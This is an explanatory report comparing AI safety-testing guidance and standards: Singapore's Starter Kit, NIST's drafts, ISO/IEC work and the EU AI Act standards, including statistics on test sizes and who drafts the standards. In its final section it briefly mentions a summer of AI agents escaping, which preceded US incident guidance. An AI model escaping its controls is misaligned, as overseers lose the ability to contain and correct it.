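| Stage | Who decides | Singapore's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Each deployer and its tester | February to May 2025 |
| Draft guidance | A public body | Draft Starter Kit, May 2025 |
| Consultation | Anyone can comment, but the public body decides what to change | Until 25 June 2025 |
| Published guidance | The public body | Version 1.0, January 2026 |
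| Formal standard | National standards bodies vote, and experts they appoint write the text | Proposed to ISO and IEC, in development |
| Legal effect | A legislature or regulator | None |

### Singapore's Starter Kit

IMDA, the agency that ran the 2025 pilot, released a draft of the Starter Kit along with the pilot's report. The draft covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. It started with seven baseline tests, and companies had four weeks to comment, according to FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world’s first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications*.

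More than 60 companies gave feedback. The current version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), adds a fifth risk, bias in decisions. This addition may have come from the pilot, where one company had worried about bias in screening job candidates, but it may equally have come from the consultation.

Several of IMDA's recommendations correspond to problems that testers met in practice, though the links vary in strength.

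| Recommendation | Observed problem | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Add other methods to fixed test sets when rare failures matter | Small test sets miss rare failures | IMDA cites the pilot's report |
| Use software that adapts its attacks to the chatbot's replies | Fixed prompts missed unusual weaknesses that are hard for people to imagine | IMDA uses the pilot's test of Changi Airport's chatbot as a case study |
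| Test an application's parts as well as its answers | A hospital's application gave correct recommendations based on wrong facts | Close match, but IMDA illustrates the point with a different fault |
| Have experts check a sample of an automatic grader's decisions | The hospital's grader had gaps in its rules | Close match |
| Generate test data from a small set of examples | Testers had trouble finding data in 13 of 17 cases | Close match |

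An earlier exercise, held in late 2024, also contributed. IMDA and partners from nine countries asked experts to test language models for cultural bias in the experts' own languages. The models showed bias in response to everyday requests as well as deliberate attacks, most often gender bias in situations involving caregiving. IMDA says the exercise provided data for building new benchmarks. In January 2026, it was still developing all five benchmarks it listed for Singapore and Southeast Asia.

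In its guidance, IMDA also repeats a mistake from the pilot report, which gives about 10,000 prompts as the number needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate. The stated confidence requires about nine times as many. Singapore's proposed international standard builds on the Starter Kit, so the experts drafting it should check the figure before they reuse it.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and recommends more testing where the risk is higher. These are sensible minimums for finding common faults, but they can miss rarer ones. By the rule of three, if a system passes all 50 prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. If it passes all 200, the upper bound is 1.5%.

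The Starter Kit also leaves each organisation to set its own pass mark, because a medical application needs to be more accurate than one that answers general enquiries. Two companies could therefore both claim "baseline safety and reliability" after meeting very different pass marks. Customers would learn more if companies published both the pass mark and the score.

Singapore can keep revising the guidance as it gathers experience. According to the AI Verify Foundation, participants in the sandbox that followed the pilot are working from the Starter Kit's list of risks. Their cases could therefore show which risks the list omits.

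### NIST's guidance and "zero drafts"

NIST has concentrated on how to run and report tests of models. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* explains that a companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics of such benchmarks. Singapore's guidance covers whole applications, including their filters and document searches, so it is closer to what a hospital or bank needs to test.

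The NIST consultation let outsiders submit evidence to the people writing the guidance, though NIST decides which comments to adopt. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents researchers' findings on the reliability of AI agents. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and suggested ways to expand it.

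NIST is also trying to speed up formal standards by writing "zero drafts", thorough early versions that a standards organisation can start from. NIST chooses the topics after hearing from companies, researchers and others. It publishes an outline and then a draft, revises the draft as comments arrive, and submits the result to a standards organisation. The organisation's members then make the decisions, and NIST expects them to change the draft further.

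NIST began the project in March 2025 with two topics. By 30 July 2026 it had released a full draft on documenting models and datasets, but only an outline on testing. The outline had been public since at least September 2025, when the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commented on it and praised the process for drawing on industry expertise (Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*).

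NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* will provide a general framework and leave specific methods to an appendix, because the methods are so diverse and some are immature. This is reasonable, since a standard that required a poor method would be hard to correct. But a tester who wants to know how to check a chatbot for outdated advice will need another source.

### International standards for testing

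ISO develops AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their AI committee had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

One of its published documents, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, explains how to apply existing software-testing standards to AI. Testers choose methods that suit a system's risks. ISO (2025) published it in November and charges 159 Swiss francs for a copy. The price is small for a large company, but a clinic that needs several standards may prefer Singapore's free guidance.

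Singapore proposed a more specific document, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the committee was due to discuss it in Singapore from 20 to 24 April 2026, at a meeting of more than 250 experts and over 35 national bodies. The document is at an early stage, although the announcement calls it a new international standard. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems* lists it as "AWI TS", an approved project to write a technical specification. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, and they need less agreement than full international standards.

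### Standards for the EU's AI Act

The European standards matter more to companies because the AI Act gives them legal weight. The process has five steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
2. Experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write a draft.
3. National standards bodies vote on the draft and anyone can comment, in a stage called the enquiry.
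4. The national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the Commission lists a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament and member states can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the listing.

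The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the first one supporting the Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October. That was 41 months after the request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering how a company manages quality, including its documentation and its control of a system over time. A company that follows it may still need to find a good way to measure how often its product fails.

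Other standards are further behind:

| Subject | Document | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent for enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

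The dates for risk management and cybersecurity come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18282*. The date for accuracy comes from *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of DIN, the German standards body. Work on the accuracy standard began last, although accuracy is the subject closest to the failures that deployers report.

The European Union has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because of these delays. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, cites late standards as one reason complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. The regulation took effect on 27 July. Duties for uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and others start in August 2028 (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

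The Commission could not simply adopt an existing international standard for quality management. It found that ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, differed from the Act in its overall aim and its understanding of risk. For example, a lawsuit is a risk to a company, but the Act addresses harm to the person who sues.

### Speed and agreement

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let some AI standards skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. They would publish these standards and address the enquiry comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure.

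The change saves time, but an error that someone points out during the enquiry could gain legal effect before anyone corrects it. If the error were in a test, a company could use the standard to defend an unsafe product, so the shortcut is easier to justify for quality management than for test methods. CEN and CENELEC could reduce the danger by answering, before publication, any comment that identifies a specific failure the test would miss.

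Guidance can change much faster than a formal standard. IMDA published version 1.0 of its guidance about seven months after its consultation ended. That version names GPT 5.2 as an example of a model that can act as a grader, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight months later. A public body can update such an example at any time, so details that age quickly belong in guidance, while a formal standard can contain the parts that should last, such as how to report the number of test cases and the grader's error rate.

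### Common methods and tests for one use

Common tests make products comparable, but they may miss what matters to a particular deployer, so most pairs in Singapore's pilot did not use them. IMDA recommends public benchmarks only where they represent the application's real context.

Standards organisations can get most of the benefit of comparison by standardising how tests are run while letting testers choose their own cases. Suppose two hospitals test their AI scribes, one in a children's ward and one in a cancer clinic. They need different cases because the drugs and doses differ. But both can run each case several times, have doctors check the grader's judgements, and report wrong doses per thousand prescriptions with an uncertainty range. A regulator could then see how thoroughly each hospital had tested, though it still couldn't rank the scribes without giving them the same cases.

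The UK government's testing framework takes a similar approach across departments, which can share methods and experience while each tests its own systems. For example, if one department wrote a test after its chatbot quoted an outdated rule, another could reuse that test with its own documents. This sharing doesn't need a vote by a standards organisation, and departments have fewer trade secrets to protect from each other than competing companies do. They still have to protect personal data, and a test that suits civil servants' work may not suit a private hospital.

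Common procedures have limits too. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step to reduce bias and "the harm may still be there". Someone has to measure outcomes after release to detect such harm.

### Lessons from other fields

In 2025 Microsoft published a review of how eight other fields test their products: civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. The review drew on outside experts and emphasised the need for rigour about what a test measures and why, standard ways of running tests, and results people can interpret when making decisions about risk.

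Microsoft sells AI products and will have to follow whatever rules emerge, so it has a stake in which lessons people draw. The three needs are sound, but they are easy for a company to accept because none of them specifies who may see the results or who can stop a release. In pharmaceuticals, a regulator can refuse to approve a drug and can demand further studies after approval. If an AI policy copied the industry's test methods without those powers, the tests would matter much less.

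Interpretation is the least developed of the three needs. Suppose an AI scribe records 198 of 200 doses correctly. Its measured error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. A standard can specify how to calculate that interval, but the hospital must decide whether an error rate of 3.6% would be tolerable, which may depend on whether a doctor checks each note.

In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published a document on good practice in evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). It excludes the interpretation of results, red teaming, and the specific difficulties of testing agents. The narrow scope probably made agreement easier, but deployers need help interpreting results, and many of the worst incidents of 2026 involved agents.

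### Who writes the standards

The people who draft a standard can make it easier or harder for their employers to meet. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people who said online that they took part in JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
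| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Numbers alone may understate companies' influence. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has a branch, so its employees can sit in several delegations. One anonymous expert described hearing similar opinions from seven people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Companies also tend to have written policies already, which Shrishak says they can offer as a first draft when a committee has no text. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they represent.

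The group's count may overstate industry's share because it relied heavily on LinkedIn, where employees of companies and consultancies may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their committee work. The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, though the "independents" could include some consultants. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry still had a majority.

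Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because CEN and CENELEC don't publish the experts' affiliations. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting must not reveal who the other participants are or whom they work for.

The Commission defends the companies' large role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialised knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. This argument is strong for testing because developers and deployers have seen failures that nobody else has. Without them, a committee might write a test that no one could run, or one that missed the most common faults.

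A company can supply evidence without controlling the decision about what level of failure is acceptable. Smaller groups have gained some influence over those decisions. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and a trade union confederation leads a task force on inclusiveness. The EU helps pay for their work on standards. The European consumer group ANEC receives an average of about €1.37 million a year, but this has to cover every subject, not only AI.

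Keeping participants' affiliations secret is harder to defend than letting companies take part. The Commission argues that drafts have no legal effect until it lists the finished standard, and that releasing working papers would harm the standards organisations' commercial interests. These reasons may justify keeping some papers private, but they don't justify hiding that a participant works for Microsoft or that a consultant represents a software company. Knowing who participants work for would help readers judge a proposal to weaken a test.

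Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. The Commission replied in detail on 12 February 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In November the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

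### From incidents to standards

An incident can lead to a new or revised standard, but it may not be the reason for a standard that follows it. The October 2026 US practices on AI incidents followed a summer of escapes by AI agents, and they are voluntary guidance, not a formal standard. NIST also launched a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that the launch followed reports of the Hugging Face breach, but doesn't say that the breach caused it. NIST may have planned the programme before the breach.

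A committee record that names the incident, quotes the old requirement and explains the new one would be convincing evidence that an incident changed a published standard. None of the main testing standards discussed here can yet be an example of this, because ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 and EN 18286 are first editions and the others are still drafts or projects. Incidents may have influenced the drafting, but that would be harder to trace.

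A planned standard, ISO/IEC 25870, will list the data that a report of an AI incident should contain. If reports include the model version, the conditions of use and the test that missed the fault, a committee could look for the same weakness across many incidents. ISO normally reviews a technical specification within three years, so the review of TS 42119-2 should come by late 2028. A deployer or public body could submit an incident to that review, along with a test that reproduces it.
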